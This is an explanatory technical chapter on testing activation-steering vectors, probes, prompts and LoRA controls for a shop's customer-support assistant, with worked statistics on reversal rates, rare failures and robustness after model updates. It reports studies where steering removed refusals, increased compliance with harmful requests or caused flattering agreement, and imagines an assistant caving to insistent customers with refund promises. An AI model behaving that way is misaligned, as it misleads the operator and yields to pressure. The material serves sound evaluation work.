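In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) added the steering vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four, rather than at every token of the reply. They call this prefix steering. Its effect can last because later tokens attend to the altered ones and because a reply tends to continue the way it began.

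A stronger push on one token can partly replace a weaker push on many. Suppose that ordinary steering uses strength λ on a set of tokens, and that the model gives token i the attention weight aᵢ. To have roughly the same effect on an attention head through token j alone, the strength must be

β = λ · (Σᵢ aᵢ) / aⱼ

If ten steered tokens each receive 2% of the attention, steering one of them at strength 1 replaces steering all ten at strength 0.1. The formula ignores the changes that steering makes to the attention weights. Even so, in a test that replaced steering on 128 tokens with steering on one, the predicted strength gave the closest match of those tried. Zhu and Zhu didn't use the formula to choose their operating points, because matching ordinary steering perfectly could also reproduce its damage. For additive steering, they tried strengths from 0.01 to 10. In their first comparison,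 they considered only strengths that kept at least 80% of the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and chose the one that gave the most control. Allowing the model to lose a fifth of its score is lenient for a business.

The experiments covered four open models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and tested control of safety, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the answer to a maths problem. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that ordinary steering gave and preserved more of the model's ability. This brief steering also influenced the format of answers that came after long reasoning. Ordinary steering was sometimes stronger, but it usually reduced accuracy more. Gradually reducing the steering strength during the reply did not consistently work better than stopping it all at once.

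Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxing the final answer. Steering was better on safety and on making models give the answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that habit. Steering may therefore be most useful when a model keeps returning to a habit despite a clear instruction. A formal tone is closer to politeness, where prompting was enough. If the shop's assistant keeps slipping into a chatty style, the engineer can try steering only the start of each reply before she steers every token.

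### Side effects on safety

A control can leave replies fluent and relevant but change how the model treats people. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured this with 18 datasets that cover nine aspects of safety. They used five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The targets were refusals, made-up facts and social bias, and for each one they also measured what happened to everything else. Their measure of side effects is

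E = √( average of (change in score)² )

over all the datasets outside the target. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. If one score rises by 0.2 and another falls by 0.2, E is 0.2, while SteerScope's composite would be zero.

Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, with drops of up to 76%. These behaviours include flattering agreement, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations unnecessarily. Steering models away from making up facts shifted their political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Side effects varied with the model, the method and the target, so results for one vector are little help in predicting those for another.

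Reasoning scores, by contrast, barely moved, with side effects below 2%, partly because Siu and colleagues discarded any setting whose next-token probabilities on ordinary requests differed too much from the original model's (an average Kullback–Leibler divergence above 0.1). Without that filter, side effects often more than doubled. An operator can run the same check with little effort, since it needs no labels and no judge. Other methods have harmed ability much more. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steering with internal features cut accuracy from 66% to 46% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 87% to 73% on a 70-billion-parameter one, while simple prompting preserved it.

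Applying the vector only to requests that resemble the target reduced side effects but did not eliminate them. It worked poorly for bias because the test questions looked too much like ordinary requests, which therefore triggered the vector too often. Even with this restriction, steering Llama 3.1 8B to stick to the text it was given made it more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests. A shop that steers its assistant to stick to the written returns policy could see the same side effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that vectors for unrelated traits change how often a model refuses harmful requests, and can make it refuse harmless ones.

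None of these studies steered for formality, so the shop has to measure these side effects itself at its chosen operating point. Flattering agreement is especially important to check, because a vector that makes the assistant more formal could also make it more agreeable. The assistant might then give in to a customer who insists that she is owed a refund, and its reply would still pass a test that measures only tone.

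## Test how often the control fails on single inputs

Most scores used to compare controls are averages over many requests. But each customer sees only the reply to her own request, and a control that improves replies on average can still make hers worse.

### A good average can hide many failures

Suppose a control changes the formality of each reply by a different amount, and that these effects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The share of replies that become less formal is then

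Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the mean is 0.5 points and the standard deviation is 1, the share is Φ(−0.5), or about 31%. If the standard deviation is 0.25, it is Φ(−2), or about 2%. The average effect is the same in both cases, but on a million requests a day the more variable control makes about 309,000 replies less formal and the steadier one about 23,000.

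Testing on more inputs doesn't reveal how often the control fails if the test reports only the mean. With 10,000 requests and a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the mean is 0.01. An average gain of 0.5 points would be statistically clear, even though nearly a third of the replies got worse.

To find the reversals, the operator has to run each test request with and without the control and compare the replies. She also has to allow for chance, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose a control raised the average score on every request by 0.5 points, but this randomness added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each comparison. About 31% of the comparisons would then wrongly suggest that the control had backfired. Averaging 16 replies per request with the control and 16 without it would reduce the standard deviation to 0.25 and the false reversals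 to about 2%.

### Steering vectors often push the wrong way

Tan and colleagues, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report this variation systematically. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 behaviours on two chat models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each test question had two possible answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. For every question they computed

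score = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the number that the model turns into a probability. A score of 0 means that both answers are equally likely, and a score of 1 makes the target answer 2.7 times as likely as the other. They measured the score at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. If the line slopes downwards, the vector works backwards on that question.

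The slopes varied widely within every behaviour, and for several behaviours almost half of the questions had a negative slope. For some behaviours, the questions formed two separate clusters, one with negative slopes. A normal curve fits two clusters poorly, so an operator should count the negative slopes instead of calculating their number from the mean and standard deviation.

Part of the variation came from irrelevant cues. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was labelled "A" and others when it was labelled "B". Whether the target answer was "Yes" or "No" also mattered. These effects appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the examples. The cues explained much of the variation for some behaviours, but most of it remained unexplained for others. The shop's messages have no answer letters, but their length or the customer's mood could have a similar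 effect. The engineer should therefore also count reversals separately for short and long messages, and for calm and angry ones.

A customer would not notice every reversal. If the score falls from 3 to 2.8, the model still nearly always gives the target answer. A rise from −5 to −4 is in the right direction but raises the probability of the target answer only from 0.7% to 1.8%. The operator therefore needs to know how many replies meet the requirement as well as how many scores moved the right way.

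### Other examples, layers and strengths help only a little

Changing the type of prompt used to build steering vectors did not make them reliable in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues built vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a prefilled answer. They tested the vectors on 36 of these behaviours with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. All seven types worked on average, and none was clearly best. But the vectors pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

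Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, posted in February 2026, adds that the seven types often failed on different questions. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type were usually hard with the others, but the effects on single questions agreed much less, and some were negatively correlated. An engineer therefore can't assume that a list of difficult requests compiled with one vector will hold for another.

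The best layer to steer also varies between inputs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, found that the best layer for a single input was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in a 32-layer model, and 6.5 layers away in a 40-layer model. They trained a small network to choose the layer from the text of each request. The table shows the share of inputs on which a difference-of-means vector moved the model in the intended direction.

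| Test | Model | Fixed layer | Layer chosen per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 13 behaviours | Llama 2 7B | 75% | 85% |
| Multiple choice, 13 behaviours | Qwen 1.5 14B | 83% | 85% |
| Truthful free-text replies | Llama 2 7B | 64% | 65% |
| Truthful free-text replies | Qwen 1.5 14B | 62% | 67% |
| Safe free-text replies | Llama 2 7B | 48% | 56% |
| Safe free-text replies | Qwen 1.5 14B | 67% | 69% |

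The free-text results matter more to the shop, and they are worse. With a fixed layer, the safety vector for Llama did no better than chance. When Gadgil and colleagues also computed a separate vector for each input, answers to 92% of the multiple-choice questions moved in the intended direction on both models, but the rate was no higher than 71% on any free-text test.

Increasing the steering strength does not solve the problem either. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths barely affected about a quarter of the prompts. A strength of 8 almost always shifted the answer, but it often made the text incoherent or off topic. On four of the five test sets, the vector that most often shifted answers in the intended direction was built for a different behaviour, which is another reason to doubt that a vector's name describes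 its effect.

### Estimate steerability before building the control

The thesis puts the earlier check on contrast pairs into numbers with two measures, neither of which needs a single steered reply. Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each pair. Separation along the vector is

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √( (var⁺ + var⁻) / 2 )

Here the software first reduces each activation to one number, its position along the steering vector. The means and variances are those of the positive and negative examples.

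In the earlier two-number model, for example, formal replies gave activations of (4, 2) and (6, 0), casual ones gave (2, 4) and (2, 2), and the steering vector was (3, −2). The agreement is 0.99, compared with 0.63 for the badly matched pairs, whose differences were (3, 2) and (3, −6). The dot product of each activation with the vector is 8 and 18 for the formal replies and −2 and 2 for the casual ones, so d′ = 13 / √14.5, or 3.4.

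Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher d′ were both associated with fewer reversals. Braun found that a trained classifier could completely separate the positive and negative examples even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This separation means little, because with 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, some direction nearly always separates the two groups. The engineer should measure separation along the vector she intends to add.

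Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the idea in September 2026 to six newer models and 38 datasets on persona, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the positive activations + total variance of the negative ones)

where total variance is the sum of the variances in every dimension. In the two-number model it is 13 / (2 + 1), or 4.3. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and it stayed close to that when they controlled for the dataset or the layer. In artificial data where they knew the true direction of the concept, the ratio closely tracked how well the vector recovered that direction, which may explain why it works.

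A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation, so a control with a good score can still work much less well than expected. Bhattarai and Alhanai also predicted the average effect. Only Braun's work, on a single model, links such measures to the share of inputs on which the effect reverses. Both studies used multiple-choice questions.

For the shop's formal tone, the check could go as follows:

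1. Write about 300 contrast pairs, run them through the model and record the residual stream at several layers.
2. Compute a vector from half of the pairs and measure its agreement with the other half. In the thesis, about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector for most behaviours.
3. Repeat the calculation after swapping the "formal" and "casual" labels in a random half of the pairs, which shows what chance alone produces.
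4. Repeat it for a behaviour that already steers well on the same model, to see what a good score looks like.
5. Try steering at the layers with the best scores, or choose another control if no layer does much better than chance.

Splitting the pairs matters because each pair pulls the average towards itself. Even if ten differences were unrelated, at right angles to one another, each would still have an agreement of 1/√10, or 0.32, with their average.

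The way the pairs are written can also inflate the score. In the thesis, pairs built from opposite instructions agreed with one another far more than pairs with only a prefilled answer, but their vectors did not steer more reliably. The shared instruction probably accounts for much of the agreement, so scores are best compared only between sets of pairs written in the same way.

### Prompts and fine-tuning lack a like-for-like test

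Researchers have measured prompts and fine-tuning differently from steering, so the finding that steering moves a third of inputs the wrong way doesn't show that it is less dependable. The closest test of prompting, by Dong and colleagues, requires a model to satisfy ten similar versions of a request. It also shows that averages can rank models wrongly. Gemma 3 27B came 17th of 46 models on the original prompts but 7th when all ten versions had to pass. In a pilot test on Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" made many replies fail. These tests record whether a reply passes, but they don't compare it with the reply the model would have given without the instruction.

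*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) comes closer for tone, because it measures how far a prompted model moves a text towards requested levels of qualities such as formality and reading difficulty. All the models tested had severe side effects on qualities the request did not mention, and better prompts helped only slightly.

For changes to the weights, researchers count negative flips, which are inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The old versions solved between 43 and 125 of a set of programming tasks, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the tasks its predecessor had solved. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports flip rates that reached more than 60% after changes of base model,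 with more flips when the new model was only slightly better. Some of its tests scored summaries on a continuous scale, where even a tiny decline counts as a flip. These figures describe developers' updates, not an operator's own fine-tuning. *FlipGuard* (2024) applies the same idea to preference training, which is closer to what the shop would do.

A flip requires the answer to change from right to wrong, while a reversal requires only a shift toward the wrong answer, so flip rates and reversal rates are not comparable. There is not yet sound evidence that a prompt or a LoRA backfires on fewer inputs than a steering vector.

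The shop can check this on its own requests by scoring the replies with and without each control. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 replies are formal without a control and 850 are formal with one. The control may have improved 150 replies and worsened none, or improved 230 and worsened 80. In the second case, about 80,000 customers a day would get a worse reply than without the control. If the control is a LoRA, the software could send the riskiest requests back to the original model. Sheng and Lu tried this in a small demonstration, but no single warning sign worked best for every task and update.

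### How many clean tests a rare failure needs

A few thousand requests are enough to measure how often a control spoils the tone. Refund promises are so rare that a test of that size may contain none. If each request fails with probability p, all of n independent tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean result at 95% confidence satisfies

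(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which for the shop's 20,000 daily refund requests means 60 promises a day.

| Highest acceptable rate | Failure probability | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One failure a day in a million requests | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
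| One promise a day in 20,000 refund requests | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| One promise a week in refund requests | 1 in 140,000 | 420,000 |
| One promise every 26 days in refund requests | 1 in 520,000 | 1.56 million |

Testing only refund requests makes the task 50 times smaller, but this is safe only if other conversations can't end in a promise, and a complaint about a late parcel easily could. The last row corresponds to the earlier estimate for the shop's combined label, probe and checks. That estimate came from multiplying error rates, and confirming it directly would take 78 days of refund requests without a promise.

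If one test fails, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A repaired control is a new control, so the engineer must start counting again on fresh requests. The 3/n bound also assumes that the judge detects every failure. If it detects only a share c of them, the bound becomes 3/(cn). Detecting 95% of failures barely changes the bound, but detecting only a sixth, as in Kruthof's human-rated sample, raises it to 18/n.

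### Tests must resemble real traffic

The 3/n rule applies only to the kind of request that the operator tested. Suppose an assistant handles 20,000 refund requests a day, and 1% of them come from customers who argue for several turns. If it gives in and promises a refund to one in a hundred of those customers and to nobody else, it makes two such promises a day. An operator who tested 60,000 single messages would see none and wrongly conclude that the assistant makes at most one a day.

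Recorded conversations are the best source of test requests, but they don't show how a customer would have responded to a different reply. To test later turns, the shop needs to simulate customers or release the control to a small share of real ones.

Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the probability of a harmful reply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. The probability often changed by several orders of magnitude, and in one case it rose from about one in a million to 19%.

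The shop should also test more than one reply per request. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 requests. When Angell and colleagues had it choose each token at random in proportion to the probabilities and drew 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. The shop should therefore test with the sampling settings it uses for customers.

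### Estimate rare failures from fewer tests

For an open model, Angell and colleagues reduce the number of replies needed by making failures common and then correcting for it. They steer a copy of the model towards the failure and draw k replies xᵢ from the copy. They then estimate the original model's failure rate as

(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the reply under the original model and q its probability under the steered copy. Suppose the copy promises a refund in 250 of 500 replies, and that these promises are on average 0.0002 times as probable under the original model. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000.

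In their tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling. A steering vector that is too unreliable to use as a control can still be useful for testing, because the correction accounts for its uneven effect. But the copy must fail in the same ways as the original. If the copy promises refunds only in blunt words, a few hundred replies may miss the original's subtler promises. Each estimate covers only one request, so the operator still needs a realistic set of requests.

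In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate the probability p that each test request triggers the failure, even if no sampled reply has failed. They then use the ten riskiest requests to extrapolate to the riskiest one in a much larger set. The method assumes that −log p for the riskiest request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

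Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 fails about 0.2% of the time, the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%, and the worst of a million about 6.5%. The shop would learn that it is likely to meet a customer whose wording carries a much higher risk of failure, even though every reply in its test was clean.

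When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a model needs more work, but the shop couldn't use it to tell whether to expect one promise a day or ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. The shop could test "I will refund you", but the forecast wouldn't cover any other way of promising a refund.

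The forecasts depend heavily on the ten riskiest requests in the test set, and they assume that later requests come from the same traffic. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, which would take a test set of 1,000 refund requests to a million more, or 50 days of requests at the shop. If customers discover a wording that gets past the control and share it online, the forecast will be wrong much sooner.

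## Test the control under deployment conditions

The failure rates measured so far apply to one system under one set of conditions. After release, customers send new kinds of messages, engineers reword the system prompt, and the provider replaces the model. A release test makes these changes and measures how much of the control's effect remains.

### Fix the settings, then change the conditions

An engineer can run the test in five steps:

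1. Divide the recorded requests into a tuning set and a test set.
2. Choose the control's wording, layer, strength and threshold on the tuning set, and write down the pass marks.
3. Run the test set with and without the control under normal conditions.
4. Change one condition at a time, such as the system prompt or the length of the messages, and run both versions again with the same settings.
5. If the control fails, repair it and repeat the test on fresh requests.

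Retention under a changed condition is

R = (a′ − b′) / (a − b)

where a is the average score with the control and b the score without it under normal conditions, and a′ and b′ are the same scores under the changed condition. Suppose a vector raises the share of formal replies from 70% to 90%. When customers write in slang, 60% of replies are formal without the vector and 70% with it. Retention is 10/20, or 50%. Dividing the two steered scores, 70/90, would give 78% and make the control look much steadier than it is.

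For the refund rule, the engineer should count promises under each condition separately and judge the control by the worst one.

### FaithSteer-BENCH

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *FaithSteer-BENCH* around this kind of test. It covers six open models, eight behaviours and four ways of finding a steering vector: contrastive activation addition, two methods that find the direction in which contrasting activations vary most, and one that uses the weights of a linear classifier. Each question has a target answer, and the main score is the average probability the model assigns to that answer. For each method and model, the researchers chose one steering strength on held-out questions and kept it for all later tests.

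The researchers then changed the conditions by adding instructions, altering the answer format, translating or encoding the questions, and building the vectors from less data. A control has to meet three requirements.

| Gate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Control | Score of at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model; accuracy up by at least 0.05; variance of the gain across questions at most 0.02 |
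| Preserved ability | Average accuracy on four general tests down by at most 0.02 |
| Robustness | At least 80% of the normal steered score under the worst condition |

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, contrastive addition raised the score on the hallucination task from 0.59 to 0.78. The gain was large enough for the control gate, but its variance was 0.04, twice the limit. If the gains followed a normal distribution, contrastive addition would have lowered the score on about 17% of the questions. General ability barely changed. Adding a role instruction to the prompt then cut the hallucination task score to 0.67.

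The control kept 86% of its score (0.67/0.78) by the benchmark's measure, which is enough to pass the robustness gate under that condition. But 0.67 is only 0.08 above the original unsteered score of 0.59, so by that comparison only 42% of the 0.19 gain remained. The true retention could be higher or lower, because the stress results don't include the unsteered model. If the role instruction alone had lowered the unsteered score to 0.50, for example, steering would still have added 0.17, or 89% of its normal effect.

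The starting figures may also be wrong. For this model, all 15 clean results on the hallucination task are identical to those on a task about accepting correction. One set is probably a copying error, and if it is the hallucination set, the real drop could be smaller or larger.

Ding and colleagues summarize all three gates only for refusal, using two methods on four models. All eight combinations of method and model failed on control, four failed on preserved ability, and seven failed on robustness.

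The robustness result is weaker evidence than it looks. In all seven failures, the worst condition was encoded text, which brought every score close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options. The models therefore probably couldn't read the questions at all. Without that condition, seven of the eight cases would have passed the gate. The one case that passed, contrastive addition on Gemma 7B, had a normal score of only 0.58, so guessing alone would have kept 86% of it.

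The models are also small (2 to 13 billion parameters) and old (released in 2023 and 2024), and every task is multiple-choice. The clean refusal accuracies are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each test had only 50 questions. A score of zero out of eight is therefore poor evidence of how a well-tuned control would perform on a current model.

The prompt changes are more relevant to the shop. On refusal, the role instruction raised the steered score of the 13-billion-parameter Llama from 0.75 to 0.86 and lowered Qwen's from 0.66 to 0.61. An engineer can't predict whether a prompt change will raise or lower the score, so she should build and tune the vector with the production system prompt and repeat the test whenever somebody edits that prompt.

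### Other ways of asking for the same thing

Rewording a request without adding a competing instruction seems to do less harm. Nadaf studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as giving a word's plural, without worked examples in the prompt. Each of the 12 tasks had eight templates, including ordinary sentences, questions and code-like notation. Nadaf built a vector with one template and applied it to the others.

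On the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the nine tasks that worked well enough to compare averaged 61% accuracy on the template that supplied the vector and 56% on the others. Accuracy fell most on English-to-Spanish translation, from 83% to 66%, and rose slightly on plurals. The style of the template made no clear difference on any of the six models. Vectors that did badly on new templates had usually done badly on the template that supplied them, so an engineer should fix a weak vector before working on how well it transfers.

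Nadaf reported results at the best layer and strength for each comparison. These figures therefore show that a good setting exists for the new wording, but not whether the old setting still works, which an operator needs to know. The tasks also have short, definite answers, unlike the task of keeping a formal tone.

### Other models

A control method that works on one model may have no effect on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods that earlier papers had tried on only a few models. They ran two of them on 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One used a function vector made from the average outputs of selected attention heads. The other replaced the residual stream at one layer with a task vector, a copy recorded while the model read worked examples.

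For each model and task, they compared the result with the model's accuracy with five worked examples in its prompt. The table shows how often each method recovered at least half, or at least nine-tenths, of that accuracy.

| Method | Recovered at least 50% | Recovered at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% of cases | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
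| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Even these figures overstate performance, because Da Silva and colleagues used the test results to choose the best setting for each case. The search helped because models need different settings. On one task, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed no effect until the vector combined 128 attention heads, while the default for small models is 2 or 16. Task vectors did work reasonably well on all seven of the larger models, those with at least 13 billion parameters.

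The third method, DoLa, compares the final layer's token probabilities with an earlier layer's and favours tokens whose probability has risen, rather than adding a vector. On the original Llama 7B, it raised accuracy on a truthfulness test from 26% to 32%. Of the nine other models, only Pythia improved, by three points. Five stayed the same, and three lost between two and five points.

Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture and found no clear pattern. A method's published success on one model is therefore a reason to test it on another, but doesn't show that it will work there.

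### Another model continues the conversation

Sometimes the model changes mid-conversation, for example when the usual one is overloaded and the software switches to another. The new model then has to continue from replies it didn't write. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. They had one model write every reply but the last and a second model write the last, then compared the result with a conversation in which the second model wrote every reply.

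The two tests used 200 conversations each. In the first, the model answers a series of questions about a passage. In the second, each of three turns adds instructions that a program can check, and the model has to satisfy all of them at the end. Of the 72 possible switches, 16 had a statistically significant effect on the first test and 18 on the second, compared with about four expected by chance.

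On the instructions, the effects ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano, to a gain of 13, when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of this may reflect how well the first model had followed the earlier instructions. The new model may also copy the format and habits it finds in the conversation. On the questions, where the passage stayed in view, some models seemed to stick to earlier answers instead of checking the text again.

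If the shop's fallback model takes over a chatty conversation, it may stay chatty even though the system prompt specifies a formal tone. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying recorded conversations through a new model before using it, and logging which model wrote each turn. They also suggest adding a short instruction when the model changes, though they didn't test this.

### What an update does to each control

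An update can mean further training, a compressed copy of the model, or a different model. Each control depends on different parts of the system.

| Control | Effect of a model update | Work for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The text carries over, but the new model may follow it differently | Repeat the behaviour tests |
| Format limit | The grammar carries over, but the allowed tokens change if the new model splits text differently | Rebuild the masks and measure accuracy again |
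| LoRA | The trained matrices fit one set of weights | Retrain, or test the old matrices if the update was small |
| Steering vector | The direction or its effect may change, and so may the usable strengths | Recompute the vector and repeat the search for a strength |
| Probe | The scores may shift while the alarm threshold stays put | Set a new threshold, and retrain if the ranking has worsened |

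If an update replaces the weight matrix W with V, loading an old LoRA gives V + BA instead of W + BA, a combination that never occurred in training. If the new matrices have a different size, the old LoRA can't be added to them. Published measurements of reuse mainly cover vectors and probes, so an operator who wants to keep an old LoRA has to test it herself.

### Quantisation

Operators often compress open models by quantisation, which stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports that the rounding moved average activations by 7% to 11% of their length with 4-bit weights and by 2% to 3% with 8-bit weights. Steering fitted on the full-precision models still reduced toxic output on the compressed ones.

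In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) computed new steering vectors on each compressed version of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new vectors were almost parallel to the original vectors, with cosine similarities of at least 0.989 at 8 bits and 0.945 at 4 bits. Steering sentiment by the same amount reduced maths accuracy about as much on the 8-bit models as on the original models. The result for 4 bits was inconclusive.

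Compression itself did far more damage to one model, Mistral 7B, whose maths accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5% at 4 bits before any steering. An engineer who compared only the steered models might blame the steering vector for that loss, so she should first test the compressed model without steering.

### Fine-tuning

Further training can weaken a control even when the training examples have little to do with it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, wrote steering into the weights of five models, using the same kind of edit that GPT-6 Astra made to Qwen. One edit made replies shorter. They then updated all the models' weights with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on general instructions.

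| Model | Tokens before steering | After steering | After fine-tuning | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 53 | 53 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 170 | 85 | 70 | 118% |
| Llama 3 8B | 130 | 76 | 64 | 122% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31 | 17 | 27 | 29% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 127 | 72 | 128 | −3% |

Retention averaged 73%, but no model was close to that figure. The figures above 100% may come from the fine-tuning rather than the edit, since Glass and colleagues don't report how the same training changed reply length in unsteered models.

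A second edit stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and supervised fine-tuning left only 31% of its effect. About 0.1% of the training examples were refusals. Glass and colleagues didn't vary that share, so it is uncertain whether these few examples caused the loss. But 0.1% of 5,000 staff conversations is five, so a handful of overlooked refund promises could matter. In a separate test with reinforcement learning on other data, both edits kept nearly all of their effect.

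Fine-tuning never reversed more than 0.8% of an edit in the weights, even where the old behaviour came back. The models apparently learned to produce the behaviour in another way. The engineer therefore has to read the replies to confirm that a control still works, because the edit can remain after the control has failed. A vector added while the model runs is easier to maintain, because she can recompute it after training.

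### A new version of the model

A direction found in one version of a model is often still present in the next, but its effects are harder to predict. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examines a vector that makes a model stop and reconsider its reasoning. A vector computed from a base model worked on the reasoning model trained from that base about as well as the reasoning model's own vector, but had no such effect on the base model itself. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors trained on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B to improve its maths gave the base version only 28% of the gain that the base version got from its own vectors.

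Usable steering strengths can differ even more between models. Bhandari and Wade used unit vectors to steer the length of replies and recorded the strength at which each model began to produce empty or endless text. Qwen 2.5 7B worked well up to a strength of 40 and Gemma 2 9B up to 200, while Mistral 7B had trouble beyond 4. Part of the difference comes from the size of the models' activations, but even relative to the typical activation, the limit was about 15% on Qwen and 50% on Gemma.

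Near the limit, the output changed abruptly. Steering towards shorter replies cut their length by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model, and slightly stronger steering produced empty replies. If a control operates close to such a limit, even a small update could push it past that limit.

Probe thresholds have a similar problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. On prompts from outside the training set, AUC (the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) changed by only −0.015 to +0.053.

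False alarms changed much more. At the original threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. AUC doesn't measure this change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the shop's probe raises a false alarm on 5% of 980,000 messages a day, and the scores of harmless messages follow a normal distribution. If an update raises every score by half the standard deviation of that distribution, AUC stays the same, but false alarms rise from 49,000 to about 124,000 a day.

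Comparing the old and new directions after a model update can't replace testing the probe. Tsatsos found that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the angle didn't predict how well the probe would work. A threshold can also fail on new kinds of text, even without an update. One that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in one collection caught only 19% to 34% in another.

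Some probes may need less maintenance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tests probes that compare each activation with those of a fixed set of reference texts. These probes held up better than standard ones after quantisation and after LoRA fine-tuning. The shop would still have to check for false alarms on recent messages.

### Checklist for the support assistant

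The shop should keep a few thousand recorded messages with correct labels and run them through the whole system after every change. It can also leave the tone control off for 1% of live traffic, which gives 10,000 replies a day for comparison. The refund controls must stay on for every customer, so the shop can only use recordings and simulated customers to test the assistant without them.

The software should log the versions of the model, prompt and controls for each reply, so that staff can trace a sudden change to its cause.

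| Change | Test before release | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody edits the system prompt | Score the old and new prompts on the same requests | Replies that used to pass now fail, even if the average is steady |
| Customers write differently | Score each language, message length and mood separately | The gap between controlled and uncontrolled replies shrinks in one group |
| Conversations get longer | Simulate insistent customers over many turns | Chatty replies or refund promises appear in later turns |
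| The operator compresses the model | Test ability with the control off, then repeat the strength search | Wrong answers with the control off; empty or endless replies with it on |
| The operator fine-tunes the model | Compare replies with the tone control on and off | The two sets of replies look alike |
| A fallback model takes over | Replay recorded conversations through it | Failures cluster in the first reply after the switch |
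| A new model assigns the labels | Run the labelled messages through it | The share of "refund:staff" labels changes although customers' requests haven't |
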